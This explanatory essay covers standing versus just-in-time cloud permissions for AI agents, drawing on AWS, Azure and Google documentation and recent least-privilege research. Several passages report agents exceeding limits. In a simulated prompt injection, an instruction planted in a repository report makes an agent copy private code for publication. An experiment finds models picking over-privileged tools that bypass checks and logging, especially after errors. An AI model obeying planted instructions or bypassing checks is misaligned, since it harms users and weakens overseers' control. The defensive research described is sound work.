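# Standing permissions and per-action authorisation for AI agents in the cloud, and what SOC 2 and FedRAMP check

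## How a cloud service decides whether to allow a request

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out storage, databases and computing power. Customers operate these by sending requests over a network, for example to start a server, read a file or give a colleague access to it. Each provider has an identity and access management (IAM) system that allows or denies these requests. The requests used to come from people and fixed programs. AI agents, in which a language model picks the steps, now send them too, often with permissions written for a person or a fixed program.

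Organisations that entrust data to a cloud service want evidence that it keeps powerful permissions under control. Many ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on the safeguards, or "controls", that a company says it operates. Pierce (2026), in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, describes it as the report that customers request from most online software companies before they buy. US federal agencies rely on FedRAMP, the government programme that approves cloud services for their use. FedRAMP calls this approval an "authorization", which is different from authorising a single request.

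### One request, step by step

AWS documents its procedure in enough detail to trace a single request. Suppose Bob, who works in human resources, wants to create a storage container, or "bucket".

Authentication comes first and establishes who is making the request. Bob is a principal, meaning a person, program or agent whose requests the service identifies and evaluates. Principals prove their identity with a credential, which may be a password for a person, or a long-term access key or temporary credential for a program. Temporary credentials expire, and they often come from a role, a named set of permissions that a principal can take on for a while. Once Bob takes on the human resources role, AWS treats the role session as the requester and identifies it by the role's name and a label for that session (AWS, 2025).

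Authorisation comes after authentication and determines whether the principal may perform the requested action. AWS's *How IAM works* gives the example of a user who may delete roles but not groups. That user's request to delete a group fails even though they have signed in successfully.

To authorise a request, AWS gathers facts about it into a "request context". AWS's *Processing the request context* lists these facts: the principal and its policies, the action, the resource, data about the resource such as a descriptive tag, and data about the environment such as the network address and time of day. AWS then compares them with the policies that apply. A policy is a document, usually written by the customer, that states which actions it allows or denies, on which resources and under what conditions. Customers attach policies to identities, such as users or roles, or to resources, such as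 buckets.

The same AWS page gives an example of a policy with a single statement, which allows the action CreateBucket on one named bucket if the requester has the department tag 123. Four requests for that bucket have the following results.

| Action | Requester's department tag | Does the policy match? |
|---|---|---|
| CreateBucket | 123 | Yes |
| DeleteBucket | 123 | No, the action differs |
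| CreateBucket | 321 | No, the tag differs |
| CreateBucket | none | No, the tag is missing |

AWS denies requests by default, so the last three, which don't match the policy, fail unless another policy allows them. AWS calls this an implicit deny, which an administrator can fix by allowing the action in another policy. An explicit deny is a statement that forbids the action, and no policy that allows the action can override it. AWS first checks all applicable policies for explicit denies and rejects the request if it finds one. The main exception to denial by default is the root user, the login that opened the account, which starts with full access.

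Larger customers add ceilings. An organisation-wide policy can cap what anyone in an account may do, a permissions boundary caps a single user or role, and a session policy caps one temporary session. These ceilings grant nothing by themselves. For permissions that come from the principal's own policies, the outcome is an intersection of sets:

effective permissions = (I ∩ O ∩ B ∩ S) − D

Here, I is what the principal's own policies allow, O is what the organisation-wide policies allow, B is what the boundary allows, S is what the session policy allows, and D is everything any policy explicitly denies. If a customer has not set one of the ceilings, its term is left out.

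Within one account, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, permissions granted by policies attached to resources add to those granted by the principal's own policies. A bucket policy that names a role session directly can allow a request that neither the permissions boundary nor the session policy allows, though an explicit denial still overrides it. Someone who reads only a role's own policies can therefore overestimate or underestimate what the role can do.

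### What the evaluation takes into account

AWS repeats this evaluation on every request. Clouds already decide whether to allow each action, so a proposal to check everything an agent does is not in itself new. The dispute is about when someone granted the authority and what the evaluation takes into account.

In the example, an administrator wrote the policy before Bob made his request, possibly years before, and it will still apply next week. The policy gives Bob a standing permission, meaning one that exists before a particular task needs it and remains after the task ends.

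The request context has fields for an address, a time and a tag, but none for the purpose of the request. AWS can therefore check whether Bob's department may create the bucket, but not whether anybody asked Bob to create it. A customer could put a project name in a tag, but AWS would only compare the tag with the policy, not check whether the work belonged to the project.

Advocates of per-action authorisation want the system to decide on each proposed action, also considering its arguments, the task and the circumstances. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that the system should check whose authority the action draws on, for what task, and through which chain of delegation, as well as which credential came with the request. It contrasts this with access "implicitly allowed by a broad credential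 granted at initialization". That contrast is slightly overstated for a cloud service, which still evaluates each call made with a broad credential. However, the policy behind the credential is so wide that hardly any call fails.

### Agents and tool calls

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* defines an AI agent as one that directs its own process and its own use of tools with little human input. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also emphasises autonomous decisions and limited human supervision.

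A tool is an operation that a developer makes available to the model, such as querying a database or sending an email. To use one, the model produces a tool call, which is structured text containing the tool's name and arguments. The model cannot carry out the call itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which other software reads the call, runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation, and the model then produces another call or a final answer.

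When a tool works on cloud resources, the software around the model turns the tool call into one or more requests and attaches a credential. The cloud service receives only those requests, not the tool call itself. Some tools do one small thing, such as reading one table, while others are much broader. For example, AWS runs a server for agents that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to models. One tool on that server can execute any AWS operation, which AWS says gives access to more than 15,000 programming interfaces. A list of an agent's tools can therefore be a poor guide to what the agent can do, and the permissions behind the tools are a better one.

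### Whose identity the agent uses

Those permissions depend on the principal in the request, and the quickest way to supply one is to let the agent use a person's credentials, as a coding assistant on a developer's laptop typically does. AWS warned in an April 2026 security blog post that developers often give such tools their administrator credentials, a shared development role or even a production role. The request then identifies the developer's user or role session, and ordinarily nothing in it shows that an agent sent it. The agent can therefore delete files if the developer is allowed to.

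AWS offers a partial remedy. When an agent goes through an MCP server that AWS operates, the server adds a marker to the request, and a policy can deny deletions that carry the marker while still letting the developer delete files by hand. But if the agent can also run commands on the laptop, it can send the same deletion straight to AWS with the developer's credentials. AWS points out that the rule does not apply to that request, because it has no marker. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agents and identity, objects to people and agents sharing credentials at all, because the organisation can then no longer hold either to account for a transaction.

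The second option is a shared service account, a non-human identity that several programs use. The service can identify the caller as software from the account's name, but if five agents use the account, the name does not show which of them sent the request or on whose behalf. The account also has to hold every permission that any of the five needs. Microsoft accepts these drawbacks during development. In Foundry, its platform for building agents, all unpublished agents in a project share one identity, so administrators do not have to set up permissions again for each experiment. Microsoft tells customers to treat that identity as having a "broader blast radius" and to publish an agent, which gives it a separate identity, when it needs tighter limits or its own audit trail.

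When each agent has its own identity, the cloud service can tell which agent made a request. Google Cloud can assign each agent a unique identifier and a certificate that lasts 24 hours, and customers name that agent directly in their policies. Other workloads do not share the identity by default, and nobody can impersonate it. Google also ties the agent's access tokens to its certificate, so a stolen token does not work elsewhere.

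Such an agent may act on its own authority, as when it runs overnight maintenance, and is then the only principal involved. It may also act for a signed-in user. In that case, Microsoft's system exchanges the user's token for one that carries the agent's identity and the permissions the user has delegated. The agent can access only what the user is allowed to access and has consented to let it access. Unlike a shared password, this token lets the service identify the agent as well as the user.

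Cloud providers disagree about how much access control needs to change for agents. AWS presents it as an advantage that agents can work with a customer's existing credentials and policies. Microsoft advises against giving agents ordinary user accounts, because sign-in rules designed for people don't work properly for them, and against using its older software identities, which it built for static, predictable programs. *What's new in IAM*, a Google Cloud announcement by Hemrajani, goes further and says that traditional controls do not suit autonomous agents at all. Microsoft and Google both sell replacements, but NIST, which does not, also concludes that agents need their own identifiers and credentials. The disagreement is narrower than the announcements suggest, because Google's new identities use the same kind of allow and deny policies as the old ones, and an agent given an administrator's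 role has an administrator's permissions even if it has its own identity.

### Fixed scripts and agents

Somebody has to decide what permissions to give whichever identity the agent uses. This is manageable for a fixed script. If a nightly backup script reads one database and writes to one bucket, a reviewer can list the calls in its source code and grant exactly those. AWS observes that an agent's code shows which tools are available, but not which ones the model will call or how it will use them. The same agent can make quite different calls for two users who word a request differently. Its calls also depend on what earlier calls returned, so a document it reads at one step can determine what it deletes at the next.

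Agents and scripts differ in predictability by degree. A script that deletes whatever file name a user types in is also unpredictable, at least in its arguments, and an agent whose only tool looks up a price is almost as predictable as a script. Agents with general-purpose tools, such as a command line, are the least predictable.

Security engineers usually size permissions by the principle of least privilege, which gives a principal only the permissions its task requires. A script's code shows which permissions it needs, but an agent's administrator has to choose them before anyone knows which calls the agent will make. Granting too few stops the agent halfway through legitimate work, while granting enough for every plausible task gives it permissions that most tasks never use. Booth and colleagues treat this as an open question, asking the public how an organisation can establish least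 privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". AWS's working answer is to assume that an agent could use any permission it holds, and to limit those permissions according to how much damage the organisation could accept if it did.

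## Standing permissions, just-in-time grants and short-lived credentials

An organisation that cannot predict which permissions an agent will need can still limit how long the agent holds them. It can shorten the life of the credential or of the permission behind it. People often confuse these two measures.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) distinguishes permissions, grants and credentials. A permission is an authorised operation on a resource, such as writing to one code repository. A grant is a policy decision that confers permissions, and a credential is the means of exercising them.

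### Short credentials, standing permissions

An agent can have standing permission even when its credentials are short-lived. Suppose a policy lets an agent assume an administrator role at any time, and AWS gives it temporary credentials that last one hour. When they expire, the agent requests new ones, and AWS issues them because the policy has not changed. Over a 30-day month, the agent could use 720 sets of credentials without losing access to the role.

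Short-lived credentials help against theft. NIST points out that anyone who obtains an API key or an ordinary access token can use it, and that these often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. A token that expired yesterday is useless to someone who finds it in a log today. Expiry does much less to limit the agent itself, or an attacker who steers the agent through a document it reads, because the agent can fetch the next token. NIST adds that not everyone who deploys short-lived agents realises that the agents' authorisations should be short-lived as well as their credentials. GSA's *Privileged Identity Playbook* (2022), the General Services Administration's guidance for other US agencies, also separates the limit on how long a privileged log-in lasts from the limit on how long the account stays valid.

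How much a permission covers is a separate matter again, as these examples show.

| Arrangement | Permission | Credential | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backup program has a permanent key for reading one bucket | Standing | Long-lived | Narrow |
| An agent can take on an administrator role at any time, with one-hour tokens | Standing | Short-lived | Broad |
| An agent asks for an administrator role and gets it for 15 minutes | Just-in-time | Short-lived | Broad |
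| An agent asks to write to one bucket and may do so for 15 minutes | Just-in-time | Short-lived | Narrow |

With just-in-time access, users must establish a business reason each time they need access, and they then get it for a limited time, according to an AWS blog post on temporary access for people. Users with standing access don't have to establish a reason each time.

Microsoft's terms for roles in Azure are more precise. An "active" assignment works without activation, while a user has to activate an "eligible" one before using it. Either can be permanent or time-bound. A six-month active assignment therefore makes the role available for every task until it expires, while a permanent eligible assignment gives no access until the user activates it. Microsoft's *Eligible and time-bound role assignments in Azure RBAC* says that an eligible role gives the same access as a permanent one,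 so changing a role from active to eligible does not narrow it.

### What "zero standing privilege" leaves standing

Security vendors call the goal of removing standing permissions "zero standing privilege", a term that SSH Communications Security's *Zero Standing Privileges (ZSP)* credits to the analyst firm Gartner. Vendors define the term differently, as NHIMG's *Zero Standing Privilege*, from an industry group on non-human identities, acknowledges. Netwrix describes identities that are eligible for roles but have no active privileges until they ask. Curity describes a system that evaluates each request at execution time and grants privileges only for that action, which is closer to per-action authorisation. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a proposed scheme for governing machine identities, describes a design in which agents "never possess a credential at rest". An agent could literally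 meet that description and still have permanent access to an administrator role, as long as it fetched a new token for each task.

Netwrix's definition is the most useful here because it concerns the permission and can be checked. An organisation meets it if no principal has an active privileged permission outside a grant. Under this definition, several things still remain in place between grants.

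Eligibility is the right to ask for access. AWS calls it a "pre-authorization" to start using access, subject to further conditions. Administrators usually give it to a person because of their job, and it stays in place between tasks.

The agent also needs a credential to identify itself when it requests another credential, a problem Surapani and colleagues call the bootstrap paradox. Their solution is to let the initial credential prove only which program is running, and to issue authority to act after evaluating the user, the policy and the proposed call. If the initial credential allows anything more, the agent still has a standing permission.

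The system that grants temporary access needs a standing permission of its own. AWS published a sample "broker", a program that takes on a privileged role after a user's request succeeds and passes the temporary credentials to the user. The broker can therefore take on any role it hands out, at any time. AWS advises customers to run it in a separate account under a specialised team, and to require two people for any change to it. The customer has replaced many standing permissions with a single, very powerful one, which is easier to protect but more damaging if compromised.

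*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a stricter version for agents. The broker issues credentials for a single transaction specified in a signed contract, rather than for a session in a role. This prevents most of what an agent could do with 15 spare minutes of access, but the broker still needs an identity and permission to issue credentials.

### A just-in-time grant, step by step

An administrator first decides who may request which access. In Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager, the administrator does this by creating an "entitlement", which lists the principals who may request a grant, the roles they can get and the grant's maximum duration. The entitlement can also require a justification or an approval.

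The principal then requests access. A person activating a role in Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's identity system, passes a multifactor check, gives a reason and can choose a later start time. Both Entra and Google's product let the requester ask for less than the full scope. Microsoft recommends doing so, and Google lets administrators require it. Without that requirement, an agent may well request the full scope.

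Next, the system checks eligibility. AWS requires the requested scope to be a subset of what the user is eligible for, so a database administrator cannot use the process to get control of the network.

A person or an automatic rule then decides whether the reason is good enough. AWS says this could be a simple approval, a vote by several people or a fully automated check, for example against an incident-management system. In Google's product, a request expires if nobody answers it within 24 hours. If the entitlement requires no approval, the request skips this step.

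Activation makes the permission usable. Microsoft adds an active assignment within seconds. According to Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview*, that service instead adds the role to the resource's policy with a time condition. AWS's sample broker fetches the credentials after checking that the user has signed in, is eligible and has an approved request that is still active.

Access can continue after a grant expires. Entra removes the assignment within seconds, but an application that has stored the user's role may go on allowing access. Google's removals take as long to spread as any other policy change. In AWS's sample, the approved duration only limits when a user can start a session, and each session lasts an hour by default. A user who starts a session in the last minute of a 15-minute approval can therefore keep working for almost an hour after the approval ends. GitHub's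 one-hour app tokens have a similar problem. According to Parkinson and colleagues, anyone who wants a shorter grant has to revoke the token early or route requests through a proxy.

These products also end access after a set time, but the task may finish or lose its purpose well before then. *Beyond Human Identity* (Mukhija and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is approved at 9:00 to buy cloud infrastructure. By 11:30 the company has cancelled the project, but the approval is still valid.

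Revocation ends a grant before it expires. Google Cloud lets requesters give up a grant when they finish, and its *Privileged Access Manager API* includes a command that revokes one immediately. Entra users can also deactivate a role, but not within five minutes of activating it. Parkinson and colleagues point out that access can outlast even a prompt revocation, because some systems cache tokens and requests already under way will complete.

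### Which features an agent can use

Vendors built most of this machinery for employees, and it does not all extend to software.

| Feature | Can an agent's own identity use it? | What the holder gets |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: eligible roles in Azure | No | A role, after activation |
| Microsoft: Entra access packages | Yes | Access until an end date |
| AWS: temporary elevated access | AWS describes it for people | Sessions in a role during an approved period |
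| Google Cloud: Privileged Access Manager | Yes | A role until the grant ends |

Microsoft does not allow eligible Azure roles for applications, service principals (the identities applications use) or managed identities (those that Azure manages for them). Microsoft says this is because they can't perform the activation steps. But an assistant working in an administrator's session acts as that administrator, so it has the role as soon as the administrator activates it.

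For agents with their own identities, Microsoft offers access packages, which are bundles of roles, group memberships and application permissions. An agent can request a package programmatically, or its sponsor or an administrator can arrange one, with one to three stages of approval. As the end date approaches, the sponsor gets a notice and can request an extension. Otherwise, the access ends automatically. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* warns that granting permissions to agents directly creates standing privilege that persists indefinitely, and access packages are a clear improvement on that. However, the agent does not activate its permissions for each task, so with a three-month package it holds them for the full three months, even when it is not using them.

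AWS (2023) describes temporary elevated access as a feature for a "workforce user" and supplies it mainly through other companies' products, which connect to its sign-in service, IAM Identity Center. Customers can also run AWS's sample broker, which is also designed for a person using a browser. A program can get temporary credentials from AWS, but as the administrator role showed, temporary credentials alone are not a just-in-time grant. A separate AWS feature, *IAM temporary delegation*, lets a software supplier's product carry out setup tasks with limited permissions for a limited time, but it is not meant for a customer's own agents.

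AWS advises customers to automate tasks wherever possible and to keep temporary human access for rare tasks that they cannot yet automate. This works well when a reviewed deployment script replaces the person, but replacing the person with an agent that has a standing administrator role leaves the broad access in place.

Google's product goes furthest because it supports agent identities and service accounts, and Google recommends letting them "self-elevate" when an automated task needs a role. If the entitlement requires no approval, the agent can obtain the role whenever it asks, and so can anyone who has taken control of the agent. Requiring a justification adds little protection by itself, because the agent writes it.

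### The arithmetic of exposure

The usual argument for just-in-time access is that it reduces the time a role is available. A role that an agent holds throughout a 30-day month is available for 720 hours. If the agent instead gets forty 15-minute grants that month, the role is available for 10 hours, a 72-fold reduction.

Credentials can outlast the approval, which makes the reduction in access time smaller. With the default settings of AWS's sample broker, a 15-minute approval can lead to nearly 75 minutes of access. Forty such approvals would give about 50 hours of access, lowering the reduction to about 14-fold. Customers can avoid this by setting shorter sessions.

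The 72-fold figure also assumes that an attacker arrives at a random moment and has to act at once. That fits someone who steals a token, tries it and gives up, but an attacker with lasting control of the agent can wait for the next grant. If the forty grants are evenly spaced, they start 18 hours apart, so the wait is at most 18 hours.

The figure fits an agent's own mistakes even less well, because an agent makes them while it is working, which is when it holds the grant. For those 15 minutes it has all of the role's permissions. At nine seconds per operation, it has time for 100 operations, even if the task needs only three. Over forty grants it could carry out 4,000. AWS argues that temporary access reminds people to be vigilant and lets colleagues see them using it. There is no obvious reason why a reminder would make an agent more careful, and a colleague who reads a notification ten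 minutes later may be too late.

Just-in-time grants also help by withholding roles that an agent's current task doesn't need. An agent summarising support tickets cannot delete a database if it has no grant to do so. This protection holds only if the agent can't get the grant simply by asking.

Parkinson and colleagues propose measuring power as well as time. In their illustration, each permission above a small baseline has a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing or 9 for administration. An agent can hold a read permission for up to 60 minutes and a write permission for up to 20. Holding permissions uses up a budget that refills gradually, which gives a limit over any period:

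total exposure ≤ b + r × t + Δ

Exposure is the combined weight of the agent's extra permissions multiplied by the minutes it holds them. The limit for a period is b + rt + Δ, where b is the starting budget, r is the refill per minute, t is the length of the period in minutes and Δ is any extra that the agent's owner approves. With the example budget of 600 units, a refill of 5 per minute and no approved extra, the limit for an hour is 600 + 5 × 60 = 900. This limit alone would allow the agent to hold five write permissions, each with a weight of 3, for the entire hour (5 × 3 × 60 = 900), although other deductions in the scheme would use up more of the budget in practice.

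Parkinson and colleagues also simulated an attack, with settings chosen to illustrate the scheme. The attacker plants an instruction in a public report in a code repository, telling the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent obtains read access to eight private repositories and holds each for between 11 and 18 minutes before the budget runs out, long enough to copy them. It fails to publish the code only because a separate rule forbids any session from combining untrusted text, private data and an outside channel. They say their bound "limits exposure rather than harm", since a disclosure can take seconds. They recommend that organisations forbid irreversible actions or require approval for each one.

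### The case for keeping some standing permissions

Some jobs run when nobody is there to approve them. In *Azure DevOps*, a question on a Microsoft forum, Gaur (2026) describes a deployment pipeline whose identity has a broad role for managing resources, and another for assigning roles, across an entire Azure subscription. Microsoft doesn't offer eligible roles to such identities, so the pipeline needs active ones. Standing access is easier to justify for a nightly backup. If a rule approves the same narrow request every night, the approval process adds a time limit and a record but no real judgement, and it is one more thing that can break.

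Scheduling approvals in advance partly solves this. Google lets requesters ask for a grant up to seven days ahead, so a person could approve a 3 a.m. job the afternoon before. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that enterprises settled for roles because nobody could set up a person's permissions afresh for every task, whereas an agent's task arrives as text, from which software can work out the permissions. The evaluation found this feasible but not yet ready to deploy. The approach depends on estimating the permissions correctly, and Parkinson and colleagues note that such estimates can be too narrow or too broad, and that new needs emerge as the work goes on.

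They compromise by using the record of past grants to suggest changes to the baseline. If an agent has needed the same permission in a large enough share of its recent tasks, the system suggests that the owner make that permission standing. It also suggests removing baseline permissions that the agent no longer uses. The owner still decides, because frequent use shows that an agent needs a permission but not that it is safe for the agent to hold it permanently. Making a frequently used permission standing seems right for the backup, which needs a narrow permission every night, but frequent use would be a poor reason to give the pipeline permanent power to assign roles.

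The granting system can also fail. AWS calls its broker an "inline dependency", meaning that users cannot get privileged access while it is down. AWS's sample broker keeps its approvals in DynamoDB, an AWS database service, so it cannot approve or check a grant while the database is unreachable. DynamoDB became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region during an outage on 19 and 20 October 2025, when a software fault removed its network address. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the service that issues temporary credentials there returned errors until 1:19 a.m., and again from 8:31 to 9:59. Customers who had set up Identity Center in the region could not sign in through it until 1:25. Machines in some data warehouses could not renew their expiring credentials, and AWS did not restore the last affected warehouse until 4:05 the following morning.

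Standing permissions would have helped less than this suggests. A program with a standing role still needed temporary credentials from the same failing service. Many people with permanent AWS user accounts also had trouble signing in, and for about an hour and a half they could not use those accounts to query Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, in any region. Outside Northern Virginia, users whose accounts were local to Redshift were unaffected because they did not depend on the failed service, not because they had standing permissions.

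Organisations therefore need an emergency route that does not rely on the usual granting system. AWS tells customers to build and test one in advance, because they may be unable to create the necessary roles during an outage. Under AWS's *Emergency failover process*, an administrator switches on a separate sign-in route when Identity Center fails, and staff then ask to join a temporary group. The roles and the trust between systems must be set up beforehand, but the group can stay empty until someone needs it, so nobody needs permanent access. Google suggests letting selected responders obtain emergency grants without waiting for approval. That is faster, but it gives those responders a standing right to raise their own permissions, which is a good reason not to include agents among them.

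## Why broad roles let agents go beyond the task

A time limit on a role does not reduce what the role permits, so an agent with a broad role could still go beyond its task before the limit expires.

1. A role covers many tasks.
2. Each task needs only part of the role.
3. The agent chooses its actions from everything it can reach, including the parts of the role that the task does not need.
4. Its choices do not always match the task.

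Some of the agent's actions will therefore fall outside the task, even though the cloud service permits them. These requests succeed without triggering an alert because the agent has not broken any rule that the service enforces.

The argument fails without the fourth premise, because an agent that always chose well could hold an administrator's role and do no harm. The risk from a broad role depends on how often agents choose badly and how often attackers control their choices by planting instructions in something they read.

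### Ten tasks, one role

Suppose an agent handles ten kinds of task, and each needs six permissions. Two of the six, such as listing resources and reading settings, are common to all ten tasks. The other four are specific to one task. The smallest role that covers everything has

2 + 10 × 4 = 42 permissions

Any one task uses six of these and leaves 36 unused, which is 86% of the role. For n tasks that need k permissions each, with c of them in common, the number that a task leaves unused is

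unused = (n − 1) × (k − c)

With 20 tasks instead of ten, the role has 82 permissions and each task leaves 76 unused. Far fewer go unused when tasks share more permissions. If five of the six permissions each task needs were common to all ten tasks, the role would have 15 permissions and each task would leave nine unused.

Every permission in the role is necessary for some task, so no administrator has made a mistake, and an access review, the periodic check of who holds which permissions and whether they still need them, would find nothing to remove. Ten separate roles would avoid giving the agent permissions its current task doesn't need, but a person or program would then have to pick the right role before each task.

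Parkinson and colleagues give a real example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of access token, which covers all of its user's repositories. The token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools on that repository. A token limited to that access would be enough for this task, but not if the user then asked the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, or to work in a different repository.

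Counting permissions is a crude measure, because one unused permission to delete a database matters more than thirty-six unused permissions to read public documents.

### Scopes, wildcards and leftovers

Real roles are often wider than the 42-permission role, partly because an administrator can only grant the permissions that a service offers. Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise software to act on their account. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, criticises OAuth for tying permissions to a type of operation. For example, a user who wants an agent to send $100 to Bob has to let it make transfers in general.

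Some tasks have no single smallest grant. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. For about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the programming interface for Microsoft's office services, more than one minimal grant would work, and the alternatives always allowed different operations. The figure for Google was 3.2%. Suppose an agent could read a meeting's details with either a permission for all calendars or a permission for all mail. Neither permission contains the other, so "grant the least" does not settle which to use. Microsoft's severity ratings don't settle it either, because the same level can include a grant that reaches 355 endpoints (the separate addresses where an interface accepts requests) and another that reaches 11. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

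Wildcards widen roles much further. A wildcard is an asterisk in a policy that matches many actions or resources, so "s3:*" allows every action on S3, AWS's storage service, including any that AWS adds later. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, measured the effect in 789 open-source applications for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs on demand. Their software used each application's source code to work out which permissions its AWS calls needed, then compared these with the developer's policy. The developers had granted 538,390 permissions, counting everything the wildcards matched. The software identified 1,896 of them, or about 0.35%, as necessary.

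That total mostly reflects the use of wildcards. The 184 applications with wildcards in their actions averaged 2,878 permissions each and held roughly 98% of all the permissions in the study. The other 605 averaged about 15. The median application had nine permissions and needed one.

The number of permissions needed is also an estimate, and probably a low one. When Yeboah-Duako and Datta ran five of the applications on AWS with trimmed policies, only 21 of 31 functions still worked as before. Even if applications needed ten times as many permissions as the software inferred, they would need less than 4% of the total that developers granted. For the median application, though, a correction of that size would eliminate the gap between permissions needed and permissions granted.

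Some of the excess permissions were dangerous. In 93 applications, functions held permissions that could let them raise their own privileges, and only 19 applications needed them. Another 12 held the kind of permissions that can switch off AWS's activity log or delete its alarms, and none needed them.

Sharing policies between functions was a large part of the problem. In 699 of the applications, a single policy applied to every function. One of them, a task-management program, had five functions that shared six permissions on a database table, although each needed only one. The function that listed tasks could also delete them. The 52 applications with a separate policy for each function averaged 23 permissions, compared with 739 for those with one shared policy. Developers who write separate policies may be more careful in general, so separate policies may not explain the whole difference.

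These were all fixed programs, whose needs are easier to predict than an agent's, so there is little reason to expect narrower policies for agents.

Other measurements are consistent with this. Parkinson and colleagues cite one study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, and a 2023 Microsoft analysis which found that identities used only 1% of the permissions they held. Microsoft sells software for managing permissions, so it has a commercial interest in that result. An unused permission may also still be needed. For example, somebody has to be able to restore a backup even if nobody has done so in the past year.

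Permissions also accumulate. Yeboah-Duako and Datta found an application with 126 permissions for an image-recognition service that its code never called. In another application, 517 of the 570 permissions were for a deployment service that the running program did not need. Providers can also widen a role without the customer doing anything. In December 2021, AWS mistakenly let its support service's policy read stored files, when the policy should have covered only metadata.

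An agent can accumulate access within a single job. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that changes a timeout in one source file, then has to make the same change in a second. The agent needs the first file and its test at the start and the second file only later, but a fixed list of allowed files would keep both files available throughout. The paper calls access that outlives the subtask that justified it "lingering authority". Access can also accumulate across tasks. An agent that starts with six permissions, gains four for each new kind of task and never loses any will have all 42 permissions by its tenth kind of task.

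### Working out what a task needs

Organisations often trim people's roles based on which permissions they have used. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRISM* that the standard methods for deriving roles from past records don't work for a new agent, because it has no records. They add that frequent use does not show that a permission is necessary. If an agent habitually uses an administrator tool when a simpler one would do, its usage log will make the administrator tool look essential.

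They replace the history with experiments. Their system runs a task in a sandbox, an isolated environment that it can reset, once with a tool available and once without. The necessity of tool t, with the other tools unchanged, is

necessity of t = P(success with t) − P(success without t)

A tool's necessity is how much an agent's success rate falls without it. If an agent completes a task 90% of the time with a tool and 88% without it, the tool's necessity is 0.02 and the agent can probably do without it. If success falls to 10%, the necessity is 0.80. Nobody can test every combination of 160 tools, so the system does 512 sandbox runs for each set of tests and trains a model to predict the rest. It then groups similar tasks into roles and assigns a role from the task's description, before the agent calls any tool. In 6.8% of sessions, it could not choose confidently between two roles, so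 it granted only the tools that both included and asked the user about the others.

To measure the benefit, Luo and colleagues imagine an attacker who takes over the agent through one tool, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the tool returns. The attacker can then move on to any tool whose inputs the first tool's output can supply, and so on. The "blast radius" is the share of high-risk tools that the attacker can reach this way from the worst starting point:

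blast radius = high-risk tools within reach ÷ all high-risk tools

When agents had access to every tool, the blast radius was 100%. PRISM reduced it to 15.9% and cut the number of tools in a role by 78.3%. One operations assistant in the tests had 47 tools, 21 of them high-risk. A blast radius of 15.9% would leave it with about three of those 21.

Those three could still include the tool that deletes the database, since the measure counts tools and not the damage each can do. Agents completed 78.2% of the 325 test tasks with the reduced roles, so an organisation would need to check what its own agents could no longer do. The tests used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models, all well behind those of late 2026. This gap matters more for task success than for the blast radius, which depends mainly on which tools are available. The blast-radius calculation assumes that an agent cannot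 use a tool it has not received, which is true only if the agent cannot get the same access another way.

Asking a model which permissions a task needs would take less work. Yan, Weng and colleagues tested this on 120 terminal tasks in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026). They gave each model an instruction and a description of the environment, and asked it to list the files an agent should be able to read, write or execute. They compared these lists with human-reviewed ones. They also ran programs to check whether an agent could finish the task with the permissions the model listed and whether an attack would succeed.

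Leading models often left out permissions that the task required while granting others that were unnecessary or sensitive. More reasoning time did not solve this, but made each model more consistent in its own kind of mistake, either granting too much or too little.

Splitting the job into two stages worked better. The model first simulated the task step by step to list everything it might need, then checked whether each entry was justified and whether it was sensitive. This improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to be too strict, and made attacks succeed less often for every model. For now, a model's list seems more suitable as a draft for someone to check than as a policy to apply automatically.

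### Which tools agents choose

Excess permissions do harm only when somebody uses them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily agents use them in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered an agent six tools that could each complete the task, three of them ordinary and three more powerful than necessary. In one scenario, the agent had to change an employee's manager. It could use a normal personnel tool, which checks the change and logs it, or write directly to the employee database and bypass the checks.

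The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Within five turns, six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Rates ranged from under 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

Yang and colleagues made the first call to each ordinary tool return a temporary error, such as a lost connection, that had nothing to do with permissions. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool before any failure in only five scenarios, but chose one in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had. Some models also made over-privileged choices more often on infrastructure tasks. DeepSeek-v3.2 did so in 46.4% of those tasks, compared with 31.8% overall. The researchers suggest that powerful operations look like a legitimate response to failure when an agent is troubleshooting infrastructure.

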